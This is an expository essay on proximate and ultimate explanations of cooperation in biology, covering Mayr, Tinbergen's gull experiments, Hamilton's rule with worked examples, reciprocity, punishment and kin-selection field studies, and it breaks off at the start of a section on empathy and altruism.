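# Proximate and ultimate explanations in the classification of cooperation mechanisms

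## What are proximate and ultimate explanations of cooperation?

Proximate and ultimate explanations are two kinds of answer to why an animal or person behaves in a certain way. For example, a young bird with no brood of its own may stay at its parents' nest and feed a chick that is its full sibling. A proximate explanation is that the chick's begging rouses an urge in the older bird to feed it. An ultimate explanation, which may be equally correct, is that siblings share genes, so birds that tend to feed their siblings have, over many generations, left more copies of those genes than birds that don't.

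The answer about the urge is proximate because it explains how the bird comes to produce the behaviour. A fuller version would cover the cues that trigger the behaviour, the rule the bird follows, its nerves and hormones, and how it grew up. The answer about the genes is ultimate because it explains why natural selection favoured the behaviour or maintains it now, in terms of fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring an individual leaves.

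### Mayr's warbler

*Tribute to Tinbergen* (Taborsky, 2014) traces the distinction between proximate and ultimate explanations to J. R. Baker's 1938 work on breeding seasons. Its most famous statement is a later article by the zoologist Ernst Mayr, from which most biologists adopted it, according to *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011). That paper also raises objections to the distinction.

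In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) gave four causes, which he considered equally legitimate, for why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August. The warbler eats insects and would starve in New Hampshire in winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right cues, whereas the screech owl nesting next to it lacks that constitution and stays put. The warbler's physiology responds to shortening days, so it is ready to migrate once the hours of daylight drop below a certain level. Finally, a cold air mass with northerly winds passed over on 25 August, and the sudden chill triggered the departure of the bird, which was already prepared to leave.

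Day length and the cold front are the proximate causes here. The lack of winter food and the genetic constitution are the ultimate causes, because many thousands of generations of selection built them into the species. The genetic constitution fits a little awkwardly, since the genes also act in the living bird by building its brain and glands, which sounds proximate. It seems cleaner to treat how those genes build a migrating bird as a proximate matter and why selection kept them as an ultimate one.

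Starvation explains the warbler's migration through the fate of earlier birds that stayed too late and left fewer young. A famine next January cannot make a bird leave in August, and this warbler may never have gone hungry. An ultimate explanation therefore doesn't describe an aim of the warbler or of nature. Mayr insisted that an individual can act purposefully, because it carries a programme for doing so, but that natural selection has no purpose. The word "ultimate" makes it easy to read such aims into the explanation, and Mayr later came to prefer "evolutionary", as Nesse (2018) notes in *Tinbergen's four questions*.

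Mayr had a practical reason for distinguishing proximate from ultimate causes. He thought biologists could have avoided many heated arguments over "the cause" of something if they had noticed that one side meant proximate causes and the other ultimate ones. His example was a passage by the physiologist Jacques Loeb about tadpoles. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb answered that feeding a tadpole thyroid gland makes the legs grow at any time, even in the youngest tadpole, which can't live on land. He offered this as a correction, but it didn't show that the earlier writers were wrong. Thyroid may well be what makes legs grow, but that doesn't explain why, in a tadpole that nobody has fed thyroid, the legs grow at about the age when the animal is ready to leave the water. The earlier writers were trying to answer that question,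 however loosely.

### Tinbergen's gulls

Two years after Mayr's article, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen proposed a finer division. He thought biologists should ask four questions about any behaviour: what causes it (the stimuli and the animal's internal machinery), how it develops during the individual's lifetime, what its function is (he wrote "survival value"), and how it evolved from what the animal's ancestors did.

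Soon after a chick hatches, a black-headed gull picks up the empty shell, flies off with it and drops it some way from the nest. Paul Ehrlich, David Dobkin and Darryl Wheye point out in Stanford University's *Empty Shells* (1988) that the trip leaves the brood alone for up to ten seconds, long enough for a crow or another gull to take a chick. Tinbergen, Broekhuysen and colleagues (1962), in *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull*, suspected that the shell, with its white lining, reveals the nest to predators that hunt by sight.

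Tinbergen's team first studied the function of eggshell removal. An empty shell can give away a brood only if the brood is otherwise camouflaged, so they laid out 82 eggs of the natural colour and 82 white ones in the dunes near Ravenglass, in north-west England. Predators took 14 of the natural eggs and 41 of the white ones, according to the titles in Tinbergen's silent film *Eggshell removal in Black-headed Gull*. Next, the team set out natural eggs under a few straws, half of them with an empty shell about 10 centimetres away. Crows and herring gulls found 39 of the eggs with a shell nearby and 13 of those without one. Predators also took fewer eggs when the shell was farther away, with 63 taken at 15 centimetres, 48 at one metre and 32 at two metres.

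The experiments do not show directly that gulls which clear their shells away raise more young, because the eggs lay in the dunes with no parent on guard. Tinbergen knew this, and Taborsky quotes him as writing that "the ultimate test of survival value is survival itself". Still, comparison with other species also suggests that clearing shells away helps by preserving camouflage. Kittiwakes and Sandwich terns, which rely little on camouflage, leave their shells where they are.

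The function also explains why black-headed gulls remove the shell more slowly than ringed plovers and oystercatchers do. Black-headed gulls nest in crowded colonies, where neighbours eat newly hatched chicks that are still wet. A parent that stays on the nest until the chick is dry and fluffy loses a little camouflage but protects the chick from these neighbours. Plovers and oystercatchers nest apart from one another, so they can remove the shell promptly without this risk.

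To find out how a gull recognises a shell, the team put dummies on the nests and varied their colour, shape, size and distance. The gulls carried off white and khaki objects most readily (khaki is the ground colour of the egg) and green ones least. A thin edge also prompts removal. A gull that found a blown egg with a flange of shell glued to it wavered between rolling it into the nest and carrying it away. Weight has the opposite effect. When the experimenters put lead in a broken shell, the gull nibbled at the shell and left it. This response to weight is presumably what stops a parent from throwing out a chick that is still halfway inside. The gull needs no idea of crows to respond to edges, colours and weights in these ways.

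The evidence on development is thinner. Gulls breeding for the first time remove shells that an experimenter has placed in the nest, even before they have laid an egg, so they do not need to have seen an egg hatch. Experience seems to adjust the response, since gulls that had sat on black eggs responded better to black shells than other gulls did, though only in a pilot test. The experiments leave the question of evolutionary history most open. The kittiwake is a gull too, so either its line lost the habit or the black-headed gull's line gained it. Grebes push their shells under water and adult hawks usually eat theirs, which might suggest that getting rid of shells is old and that the kittiwake lost the habit, but this comparison covers too few species to be strong evidence.

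Later biologists sorted Tinbergen's four questions into two pairs. In Nesse's version, causation and development are proximate, while function and evolutionary history are evolutionary, or ultimate. The terms can be confusing because Mayr called the study of mechanisms "functional biology", whereas function in Tinbergen's sense is ultimate. Function causes most of the difficulty in the literature on cooperation, where "ultimate explanation" nearly always means an account of why selection favours helping.

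Tinbergen's four categories overlap. Taborsky objects that survival value helps drive evolutionary history, so the two can hardly be separate questions, and that development has both mechanisms and effects on fitness. Tinbergen himself called his classification "pragmatic rather than logical", and he wanted biologists to integrate the four answers as well as distinguish them. Taborsky's replacement scheme has different rows but keeps the division into proximate and ultimate.

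### The evolutionary problem of cooperation

Eggshell removal helps the gull's own chicks, so it is easy to see why selection favours it. Helping others is harder to explain. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) pose the question biologists have asked since W. D. Hamilton's work in the 1960s: why would an individual do something that benefits another but appears to reduce its own chances of reproducing? If selection favours whatever leaves the most offspring, a tendency to help others reproduce while leaving fewer offspring oneself should die out.

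An individual gains direct fitness by producing offspring and indirect fitness by helping others who carry the same genes to reproduce. Inclusive fitness is the sum of the two. Relatedness, written *r*, measures how genetically similar two individuals are compared with the population average. The comparison matters because if everyone in the population already carries a gene, helping one carrier over another does not make the gene more common. Kin selection is the selection of a trait through its effects on the fitness of relatives.

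Hamilton classified social behaviours by what they do to the direct fitness of the individual that acts and of the individual on the receiving end. West and colleagues fill in the scheme like this:

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

The altruism in the table is evolutionary altruism, behaviour that lowers the actor's lifetime direct fitness and raises the recipient's. Because gains and losses are counted over a whole lifetime, if a bird goes hungry today to feed another and next month gets back more than it gave, its act is classed as mutual benefit rather than altruism. Evolutionary altruism has no necessary connection with psychological altruism, which is a motive to benefit another for the other's own sake, so a plant or a bacterium could be an evolutionary altruist.

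Cooperation spans two categories in the table, including all evolutionary altruism and some mutual benefit. West and colleagues define it as behaviour that benefits a recipient and that selection favours at least partly *because* it benefits the recipient. An elephant that drops dung benefits dung beetles, but this is not cooperation, since elephants would produce dung even if there were no beetles. If two species of bacteria fed on each other's waste, and one had evolved to produce more waste because its better-fed partner then produced more in return, that would count as cooperation. It is therefore impossible to tell whether an act is cooperation just by watching it, without knowing something about why selection favours it.

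For help that costs the helper direct fitness, Hamilton found the condition under which it spreads. *c* is the cost to the actor and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both in offspring over a lifetime, and selection favours the behaviour when

*rb* > *c*.

For full siblings, *r* is 0.5. Each parent passes on one of its two copies of any gene at random, so if the helper has a rare gene from its mother, there is an even chance that a full sibling has it too. Suppose that the bird at the nest raises one fewer offspring of its own because it helps (*c* = 1), and that the sibling it feeds later has three more than it would have had without help (*b* = 3). Then *rb* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours helping. If the sibling gains only 1.5 offspring, *rb* is 0.75 and selection works against helping. Selection therefore favours helping a full sibling only when the sibling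 gains more than twice what the helper loses.

Counting copies of the gene gives the same result, and *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* (2014) presents this reasoning as the basis of the rule. It doesn't matter whose body carries the copies, as long as the gene leaves more of them than its alternative. An offspring has a 50% chance of inheriting the helper's copy, so the gene loses half a copy on average when the helper gives up one offspring. The sibling has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, and if it does, each of its three extra offspring has a 50% chance of inheriting it. The gene therefore gains 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of a copy on average, for a net gain of a quarter of a copy.

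If the recipient is unrelated, *r* is zero and the condition becomes 0 > *c*. The cost must then be negative, which means that the act increases the helper's own lifetime fitness. Such acts belong in the mutual-benefit box of the table. Under the rule, selection can therefore favour help in two broad ways, through the helper's direct fitness or through its indirect fitness by way of relatives.

Biologists who apply Hamilton's rule usually assume that selection is weak and that costs and benefits simply add up. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011) describes an experiment with evolving robots whose genetics violated most of the usual assumptions, and the rule still correctly predicted when altruism would evolve. A more general version holds for every case of natural selection, but its generality is also a weakness. *The inclusive fitness controversy*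 (2017) acknowledges that it is debatable what, if anything, such an abstract rule explains. The rule also has no term for what goes on inside the helper. The values of *r*, *b* and *c* would be the same whether the bird fed its sibling out of tenderness, out of habit, or as an automatic response to a red gape.

### Answering one question with the other

A common mistake in writing on cooperation is to treat proximate and ultimate explanations as rivals, or to substitute one for the other. Someone might argue that kin selection doesn't explain why a bird helps at the nest, because the bird is responding to begging chicks. Someone else might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the bird isn't *really* responding to a hungry chick and is only spreading its genes. Both mistakes come from treating "why did it help?" as a single question with only one answer.

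Proximate and ultimate explanations are still confused decades after Mayr's warning. In *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) found the two conflated in parts of the evolutionary literature on human behaviour, and singled out cooperation as one of three problem areas. In *Through Time and Across Traits*, Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026) review hypotheses about human evolution more broadly and conclude that many do not compete directly, because they address different questions. For example, they cite work that sorts supposedly rival hypotheses about the growth of the human brain into one about what a larger brain was good for, one about the mechanism and one about the timing of development, all of which could be true.

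Proximate and ultimate explanations normally fit together because each supplies what the other leaves out. Selection can act only on what animals do, and an animal does nothing without some mechanism that makes it act. Saying that a helpful act raises inclusive fitness therefore does not fully explain it. If a bird feeds its siblings, for example, some mechanism must make it bring an insect when a sibling begs. But a physiologist's description of the urge to feed begging chicks, however good, does not explain why that urge is common in the population when birds could have had other urges. Explaining that requires knowing what happened to the birds that had the urge and to those that did not.

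One cannot simply infer a proximate explanation from an ultimate one, or the reverse. West and colleagues describe two ways help can reach relatives. An animal may recognise its kin and favour them, or it may help all its neighbours alike in a species whose members seldom move far from where they were born, so that most neighbours are kin. Kin selection is the ultimate explanation in both cases, but the proximate explanations differ, and in the second case the animal need not be able to tell a sibling from a stranger.

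The proximate and ultimate answers constrain each other, so a proximate finding can count as evidence about an ultimate claim. Suppose the helper feeds any chick that begs in the nest, related or not. Kin selection could still explain the helping, but only if the chicks in that nest have usually been relatives, which field biologists can check.

Competing explanations are easiest to find among answers to the same question. In many birds and mammals that breed cooperatively, a larger group may survive better or find more food. A helper then gains by rearing others' young, even unrelated ones, because they will enlarge the group it lives in. This explanation by direct fitness competes with the explanation by indirect fitness. A single act of help can bring both kinds of benefit, so the disagreement is often about how much each contributes, which West and colleagues count among the major questions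 in the study of cooperative breeding.

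## When are reciprocity and punishment alternatives to kin selection?

Writers on cooperation often present reciprocity as the main alternative to kin selection. On this view, animals help relatives because relatives share their genes, and they help non-relatives because non-relatives help them in return. Whether the two are alternatives depends on what "reciprocity" means. Biologists use the word both for a reason why selection favours helping and for a way of deciding whom to help.

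### Two meanings of reciprocity

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that selection could favour help between unrelated individuals if they took turns. A bird that feeds a hungry neighbour gives something up, but if the neighbour later feeds it in return, the helper may leave more offspring over its lifetime than a bird that never helps. This is return-benefit reciprocity, an ultimate explanation in which selection favours helping because it brings the helper later help. The helper gains direct fitness, whereas kin selection works through effects on relatives. A biologist can therefore ask which of the two explains a case of helping, or how much each contributes.

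"Reciprocity" can also mean a reciprocal rule, such as "help those who have helped you". Such a rule is a proximate explanation. It describes what an animal responds to but doesn't explain why selection favoured that response. Kin selection might be the reason, so the rule isn't an alternative to kin selection.

Both meanings of reciprocity appear in *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity* (2023), a study of reindeer that suckle one another's calves. It lists reciprocity beside kin selection as a way cooperation can evolve. It also lists direct reciprocity as a decision rule that animals follow, beside kin discrimination (treating relatives differently from others). Each list contains one kind of explanation, so it is a mistake to ask whether "kin selection" from the first or "help those who helped you" from the second is correct.

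A return benefit is easy to confuse with a reciprocal rule because the benefit often depends on the rule. If a bird's neighbours feed only those who have fed them, a bird that refuses to help will go without food later, so the neighbours' rule is part of the reason helping benefits the helper. But a return benefit can exist without a reciprocal rule. Some plants and insects feed ants, which drive off predators to protect their own food supply. Bshary and Bergmüller, in *Distinguishing four fundamental approaches to the evolution of helping* (2008), call this pseudo-reciprocity, because the ants benefit whoever feeds them by acting in their own interest, not by repaying the food.

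A reciprocal rule can also evolve for reasons other than return benefits. In a hypothetical bird species, chicks might get all their food from parents and older siblings, and then as adults help whoever fed them. Their rule would be reciprocal, but it would lead them to help close relatives, so kin selection could favour it even if the helpers never got anything in return.

Trivers's name for his idea, "reciprocal altruism", has probably added to the confusion. In Hamilton's scheme, help that increases the helper's lifetime direct fitness is mutual benefit rather than altruism, and West and colleagues report that Hamilton thought the name was poor. They suspect that it encouraged people to treat kin selection and reciprocity as the two leading explanations of cooperation, although reciprocity is only one of many ways helping can raise direct fitness.

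The theory of reciprocal altruism also implies nothing about what reciprocators feel. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* (2017) criticises writers who treat it as a theory of shrewd, self-regarding calculation. Trivers himself suggested a different motive, moralistic aggression.

### A worked example

Suppose, as with the helper at the nest, that an act of help leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more (*c* = 1, *b* = 3). Under Hamilton's rule, selection then favours helping a full sibling (0.5 × 3 = 1.5 > 1), even if the sibling never reciprocates.

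Suppose two unrelated animals can each help the other or not whenever they meet, and after each meeting they meet again with probability *w*. A reciprocator plays tit-for-tat, which means it helps at the first meeting and then does whatever its partner did last time. A defector never helps.

Let *w* be 0.5. Two reciprocators help each other at every meeting, so each gains *b* − *c* = 2 per meeting. The expected number of meetings is 1 + *w* + *w*² + ..., which adds up to 1/(1 − *w*), or 2. A reciprocator facing reciprocators therefore earns

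(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) = 2/0.5 = 4.

A defector facing a reciprocator gains 3 and loses nothing at the first meeting. Its partner then stops helping, so its total stays at 3. Where most animals are reciprocators, selection favours reciprocating.

If *w* is only 0.2, the animals meet 1.25 times on average. The reciprocator earns 2/0.8 = 2.5 and the defector still earns 3, so selection favours defecting. The two strategies break even at *w* = *c*/*b*, which is one third here. Relatedness must also exceed one third for unconditional help to satisfy Hamilton's rule.

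Return benefits explain the persistence of reciprocity more easily than its origin. A lone reciprocator in a population of defectors loses 1 at each first meeting and never gets anything back, so it does worse than the defectors however high *w* is.

Kin selection can get reciprocity past this obstacle. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, put both processes into one model. Their *r* is the probability that an animal meets its own type over and above chance, as happens among relatives. Their *w* is the probability that an animal knows its partner's strategy, which is not quite the *w* used above, but the algebra gives the same condition in both versions. Reciprocators resist defectors when

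*b* − *c* > (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)*b*.

When *r* = 0.2 and *w* = 0.2, neither is enough alone, because *rb* is only 0.6 and reciprocators lose at *w* = 0.2, as calculated above. Together they are just enough, because the left side is 2 and the right side is 0.8 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.92. A reciprocator still earns 2.5, but a defector now meets another defector a fifth of the time and gets nothing from it, so its average payoff falls from 3 to 2.4.

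Relatedness also helps reciprocators when they are rare. With *w* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.25, the relatedness of half-siblings, a rare reciprocator meets its own type a quarter of the time and earns 4, and otherwise loses 1. Its average is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25, which is more than the zero that defectors earn from one another, so reciprocity can spread. Unconditional help would fail here because *rb* is 0.75, less than the cost of 1. Kin selection and reciprocity are therefore both necessary to explain cooperation in such a population, so they are not alternatives.

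### Warmth towards childhood companions

In the example, selection clearly favours helping in two cases, between full siblings and between unrelated partners with an even chance of meeting again. A single proximate mechanism could produce the helping in both. Animals might, for instance, feel warmth towards the companions they grew up with, help them because of it, and feel less of it towards any who refuse to help in turn.

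In a species whose young grow up among siblings, warmth towards those they grew up with directs help to relatives, so kin selection can maintain it. In another species, unrelated young grow up together and stay neighbours as adults. There the same warmth directs help to partners who will probably be around to return it, so return benefits can maintain it. Cooling towards defectors matters more in the second species, because a defector could otherwise collect help at every meeting. A physiologist might find the same cues, hormones and feelings in both species, if animals have such feelings, and could not tell from these why selection had favoured the warmth.

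People seem to have something like this mechanism. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* (2020) reports that living together affects sibling relations more than genetic relatedness does. This is consistent with kin selection. If children who grew up in one household were usually siblings in the past, a disposition to care for the children one grew up with would have directed help mostly to kin. It would also produce affection between step-siblings.

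The mechanism might even link the two kinds of benefit. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl, Carter and colleagues, 2025) discusses the hypothesis that birds learn who their kin are from who is at the nest. An unrelated bird that helps there could then be mistaken for kin and receive help later. Other biologists have called this "kinship deceit", but it is also reciprocity in a broad sense, because giving help leads to receiving it.

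### Kin selection and reciprocity in one species

Earl and colleagues studied nine social groups of superb starlings in Kenya, where the birds help both kin and non-kin. Over 20 years and 40 breeding seasons, they recorded which birds fed other birds' chicks or guarded their nests. Many group members are immigrants, and average relatedness within groups is only about 0.08.

The helpers favoured kin. A rise in relatedness from 0 to 0.19 was associated with a 76% rise in the rate of helping. But more than half of the help from birds living in their birth group went to non-kin, and birds often helped at an unrelated pair's nest when they could have helped at a relative's on the same day.

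Starlings also swap roles between seasons, so a helper can later get help from a bird it once helped. The team saw this in 142 of the 528 pairs in which they could have observed it. With kinship controlled for, helping rates were about 2.7 times as high in reciprocating pairs as in others. Immigrants accounted for most of this effect. Females that stayed in the group where they were born never bred there, so no bird could return their help at a nest of their own.

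Earl and colleagues needed at least 27 breeding seasons of data to detect reciprocal helping but only three to detect the preference for kin, so a shorter study would probably have credited kin selection alone. They expect kin selection and reciprocity to coexist, since reciprocity can only develop where animals already help for some other reason. They object to the habit of counting any evidence for kin selection as evidence against reciprocity.

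Earl and colleagues also suggest that direct fitness influences helping in starlings more than indirect fitness does. That seems plausible, but their analysis measured who helped whom, not how many offspring each kind of help eventually brought the helper. Observation alone also cannot establish that a starling helps *because* its partner helped before. The partner may have returned some benefit as a by-product of looking after itself, as ants do. Earl and colleagues propose experiments with recorded calls, which could make a bird seem more or less helpful than it is.

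### Kin selection without kin recognition

People also confuse proximate and ultimate explanations when they assume that kin selection requires kin recognition. Recognition is only one proximate way of directing help to relatives, and staying near one's birthplace can also have this effect.

*Does kin discrimination promote cooperation?* (2020) lists a third way for help to reach partners who are related in the sense that matters to the theory. A gene may produce both a visible mark and a tendency to help others with that mark, whoever their parents are. Biologists call this the greenbeard effect, after an imaginary gene that gives its bearers green beards. Bshary and Bergmüller regard it as unstable, because a mutant with the beard but not the helpfulness would receive help without giving any.

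Kanwal and Gardner (2022), in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, point out that staying near home could explain altruism even in organisms too simple to recognise anyone. But relatives who live side by side also compete for the same food and space. If a neighbourhood has room for only so many young, the three extra offspring of a sibling may displace nieces and nephews. In the simplest models, where every individual leaves home with the same fixed probability, this competition exactly cancels the advantage of having kin nearby. Kanwal and Gardner show that the advantage returns if individuals can leave in response to crowding. More individuals then leave the more altruistic neighbourhoods, which eases competition among the relatives who remain.

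Long-tailed tits recognise kin, but imperfectly. *Ecological and demographic drivers of kin‐directed cooperation in a social bird* (Morinay, Woodward and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 years of research, mostly from a valley in Sheffield. When a pair's nest fails late in the season, one of the pair may help to feed the chicks at a neighbour's nest. When experimenters gave such birds a choice between equally distant nests of kin and non-kin, the birds preferred kin. Yet 30% of 181 helpers were helping pairs they were not related to.

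These helpers apparently gain nothing directly. The long-term study detected no benefit to their survival or later breeding, and helping seems to reduce survival once the analysis accounts for the fact that only birds in good condition help. More likely, the helpers mistake unrelated birds for relatives. Tits learn their calls in the nest from the birds that feed them, and they tend to help birds whose calls resemble their own. When they help an unrelated pair, the pair's calls resemble theirs about as closely as a relative's would. On this account, tits help birds that sound familiar, and kin selection maintains this rule because those birds are relatives often enough. The average relatedness of helpers to the brood, including cases of mistaken identity, is 0.17.

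The same caution applies to *Direct benefits explain interspecific variation in helping behaviour among cooperatively breeding birds* (2017), which found that differences in relatedness account for an average of only about 10% of the variation in helping effort within bird species, and concluded that kin selection alone cannot explain helping. But the 10% does not measure how much kin selection contributes. If a bird's neighbours were all equally related to it and it helped them all equally, relatedness would explain none of the variation, even if kin selection were the only reason it helped. The frequency of help to non-relatives in many species is better evidence for direct benefits, although some of this help may be error, as with the tits.

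### How much thought does reciprocity need?

Many biologists doubted that reciprocity could be common in animals because it seemed too cognitively demanding. *Do pet dogs reciprocate the receipt of food* (2024) lists the supposed requirements: recognising individuals, judging quantities, tolerating delay and remembering past encounters. Bshary and Bergmüller cite a proposal that many animals meet the same partners repeatedly but can't keep track of who owes what. If so, return benefits would be available, but the animals would lack the proximate means of obtaining them.

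Reciprocity may not require animals to keep track of past exchanges. *An evolutionary Ockham's razor to reciprocity* (2014) argues that an emotional record is enough. An animal that comes to like those who treat it well will tend to treat them well in turn, without calculating or expecting a reward. Earl and colleagues likewise point to simple learning, such as avoiding partners associated with bad experiences.

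Experiments with rats fit this simpler picture. In *Norway rats recruit cooperation partners based on previous receipt of help* (2024), some partners freed a female rat from a confinement tube and then cooperated with her, while others did neither. In a later task that required two rats, the females coordinated more often and more quickly with the partners that had helped them, regardless of kinship. This supports a reciprocal rule over kin discrimination as the proximate explanation. It does not settle the ultimate explanation, because kin selection could have helped to establish the rule if wild rats exchange favours mostly with relatives.

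The rats were responding to help they had already received. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* (2026) distinguishes this backward-looking reciprocity, which is widespread among animals, from helping someone in the expectation of a later return, which researchers have documented only in humans. Return-benefit reciprocity does not require such expectations, despite its name. Selection can favour repaying old favours because a rat that repays them may receive new ones, even though the rat does not anticipate them.

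Some researchers doubt that animals reciprocate much. *Precise time-matching in chimpanzee allogrooming does not occur after a short delay* (2018) describes their view that apparent reciprocity in animals mostly consists of exchanges in which both sides gain at once. It also reports that when chimpanzees return grooming after a short delay, they do not match the amount of time they were groomed. This result counts against the idea that chimpanzees track exactly how much grooming they owe. It is weaker evidence against a general liking for helpful partners, which would be unlikely to produce exact repayment.

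Even when the help animals give matches the help they get, they may not be following a reciprocal rule. Suppose each animal helps whichever companion is closest to it in age. If B is A's closest companion in age, then A is probably B's, so their help will tend to balance even though neither responds to what the other has done. Researchers have proposed this "symmetry-based reciprocity" as an undemanding mechanism that might be common in nature.

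In *Symmetry-based reciprocity*, Campennì and Schino (2016) tested this mechanism in computer simulations with 50 agents. In one version, each agent carried an arbitrary number and helped the candidate with the most similar number; in another, it helped the nearest candidate. Both versions reproduced the correlation between help given and help received that observers see in real groups. Campennì and Schino then let agents reproduce according to their payoffs and added selfish agents that accepted help but gave none. The selfish agents won every time, even when the benefit of help was 50 times its cost. Similarity in age or position doesn't predict whether a companion will help, so the helpers kept helping the selfish agents.

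Ultimate reasoning thus counted against a proximate hypothesis that had matched the observed behaviour. Campennì and Schino only provisionally recommend that biologists abandon the hypothesis, and their conclusion depends on how they built the model. They reassigned numbers and positions at random in every generation, which prevented relatives from ending up together. If animals of similar age were often siblings or cousins, kin selection might maintain the same rule.

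### Why selection might favour punishment

To explain punishment, we need to know why the threatened animal cooperates and why the punisher attacks. The first question is easier to answer. If others attack cheats, an animal can raise its direct fitness by cooperating, because it avoids being attacked. Punishing, however, takes time and energy and risks injury. West and colleagues describe three ways in which selection could favour it, and the numbers from the worked example can illustrate them. Suppose that attacking a cheat leaves the punisher with one fewer offspring.

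The attack may make the cheat cooperate more with the punisher or its group. If the punisher has three more offspring as a result, punishing raises its direct fitness. Alternatively, the cheat may cooperate more with the punisher's full sibling. If the sibling has three more offspring, the punisher gains 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 in indirect fitness and loses 1 in direct fitness. West and colleagues call this altruistic punishment. The cheat may also never reform but, once injured, compete less successfully with the punisher's sibling. If the sibling has three more offspring as a result, the punisher again gains 1.5 in indirect fitness and loses 1 in direct fitness. This is spiteful punishment, since both the punisher and its victim lose direct fitness.

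All three attacks could look the same, and the same anger at cheats could drive them, so the explanation "It punishes because cheating makes it angry" is compatible with each account. Punishment is an alternative to kin selection only if the punisher gains directly, because kin selection itself favours punishing in the altruistic and spiteful cases. West and colleagues advise against labelling punishment with terms such as "altruistic" before working out who benefits.

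Cleaner wrasse offer a fairly clear case of direct benefit from punishment. These fish eat parasites off larger fish, their clients, but sometimes cheat by eating the client's mucus. Bshary and Bergmüller describe experiments in which clients responded aggressively to cheating, and the cleaner then treated the same client better at their next meeting. Because the client that punishes also receives the benefit, kin selection is not needed to explain the punishment.

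Egg-eating among ants, bees and wasps is harder to classify. In some species, workers eat other workers' eggs and attack the workers that laid them. Colony members are usually relatives, and Bshary and Bergmüller consider it unclear how much relatedness influences this policing.

Punishment also differs from sanctions. Legumes house bacteria in root nodules and feed them in exchange for nitrogen, and a plant stops maintaining nodules whose bacteria supply too little. This sanction saves the plant resources straight away, so it can benefit the plant even if the two never interact again. Punishment leaves the punisher worse off at first and benefits it directly only if it changes later behaviour, which requires further meetings. Selection therefore favours the two under different conditions, even though an observer might call both "punishing a cheat".

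### Sorting the mechanisms

Much of the confusion comes from the word "mechanism", which means different things to different researchers. Bshary and Bergmüller distinguish four approaches to helping and illustrate them with someone who pays a restaurant bill for an unrelated companion. Researchers who study evolutionary pathways ask whether paying raises direct or indirect fitness, and here it would have to be direct. An ecologist observes that humans are long-lived and social, so the two are likely to meet again. A game theorist works out the costs, benefits and chance of another meeting, and asks how the payer could enforce repayment. A social scientist asks whether generosity feels good and stimulates reward centres in the brain.

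Researchers in the first two fields use "mechanism" to mean the direct or indirect fitness benefit that promotes helping. Game theorists use the word for ways of controlling a partner, such as rewarding it, punishing it or switching to another. Social scientists use it to mean guilt, pleasure or the hormone oxytocin.

The four approaches don't divide neatly into proximate and ultimate explanations. Bshary and Bergmüller introduce all of them as parts of an ultimate question about adaptive value, but guilt and oxytocin plainly help explain how cooperation works, which is a proximate question. Game theory contributes to both kinds of explanation. The rule an animal follows is part of how it behaves, while calculating that the rule outperforms its competitors helps explain why selection favoured it.

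Bshary and Bergmüller object mainly to lists that mix levels. One textbook on animal cooperation sorts its examples into by-product mutualism, reciprocity, kin selection and group selection. A well-known 2006 article by the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak lists five "mechanisms" for the evolution of cooperation: kin selection, direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity, network reciprocity and group selection. In Bshary and Bergmüller's view, kin selection is a pathway to higher fitness, direct and indirect reciprocity are strategies, and the network and group models describe settings that can make direct or indirect benefits possible.

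They suggest two ways to match the levels of explanation. One could compare kin selection with enforced direct benefits, since both are reasons why selection favours helping, or compare reciprocity with a rule such as "help those whom your mother raised", since both are ways of choosing whom to help.

The table below sorts some common "mechanisms" by whether they are proximate or ultimate explanations. "Ambiguous" marks terms that can be either, or that describe a circumstance in which helping evolves.

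| "Mechanism" | Question it answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Why | Helping spreads through its effects on relatives |
| Return-benefit reciprocity | Why | Helping brings later help to the helper |
| By-product benefits, including those of a larger group | Why | The helper gains although nobody repays it |
| Kin recognition | How | A way of telling relatives from others |
| Reciprocal rule, such as tit-for-tat | How | Makes helping depend on what the partner did before |
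| Empathy, guilt, warmth, oxytocin | How | Motives and physiology that produce helping |
| Strong reciprocity | How | A disposition to reward and punish, though some writers offer it as a reason why cooperation evolved |
| "Reciprocity" without further explanation | Ambiguous | May mean the return benefit or the rule |
| Punishment | Ambiguous | Anger and attack are part of how; the gain from punishing, or from avoiding punishment, is part of why |
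| Greenbeard effect | Ambiguous | Combines a way of recognising partners with an indirect fitness benefit |
| Limited dispersal | Ambiguous | A circumstance that surrounds animals with kin, so that even indiscriminate help can reach relatives |
| Competition between groups | Ambiguous | A circumstance that can make helping pay directly, indirectly or both |

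## Is empathy an alternative to an evolutionary explanation?

Empathy is a proximate explanation of helping, so it is compatible with an evolutionary one. A woman who comforts a lost child usually does so because the child's crying upsets her. That explains what she did, but leaves open why so many people are distressed by a stranger's crying, when they might have felt indifferent or annoyed. An evolutionary explanation of that response doesn't require her to be trying to spread her genes.

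### Altruism in motive and in effect

The word "altruism" causes much of the confusion, because it can refer to a motive (psychological altruism) or to an effect on fitness (evolutionary altruism). The two can occur together, but either can also occur alone. *Unto Others* (1998), by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, spends roughly half its length on each.

A honeybee that stings an intruder dies, and the rest of the hive benefits. This is evolutionary altruism, whatever the bee's motive. In *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* (2008), the primatologist Frans de Waal calls the bee the prototypical altruist in the biological sense and adds that her motivation is more likely aggressive than benign.

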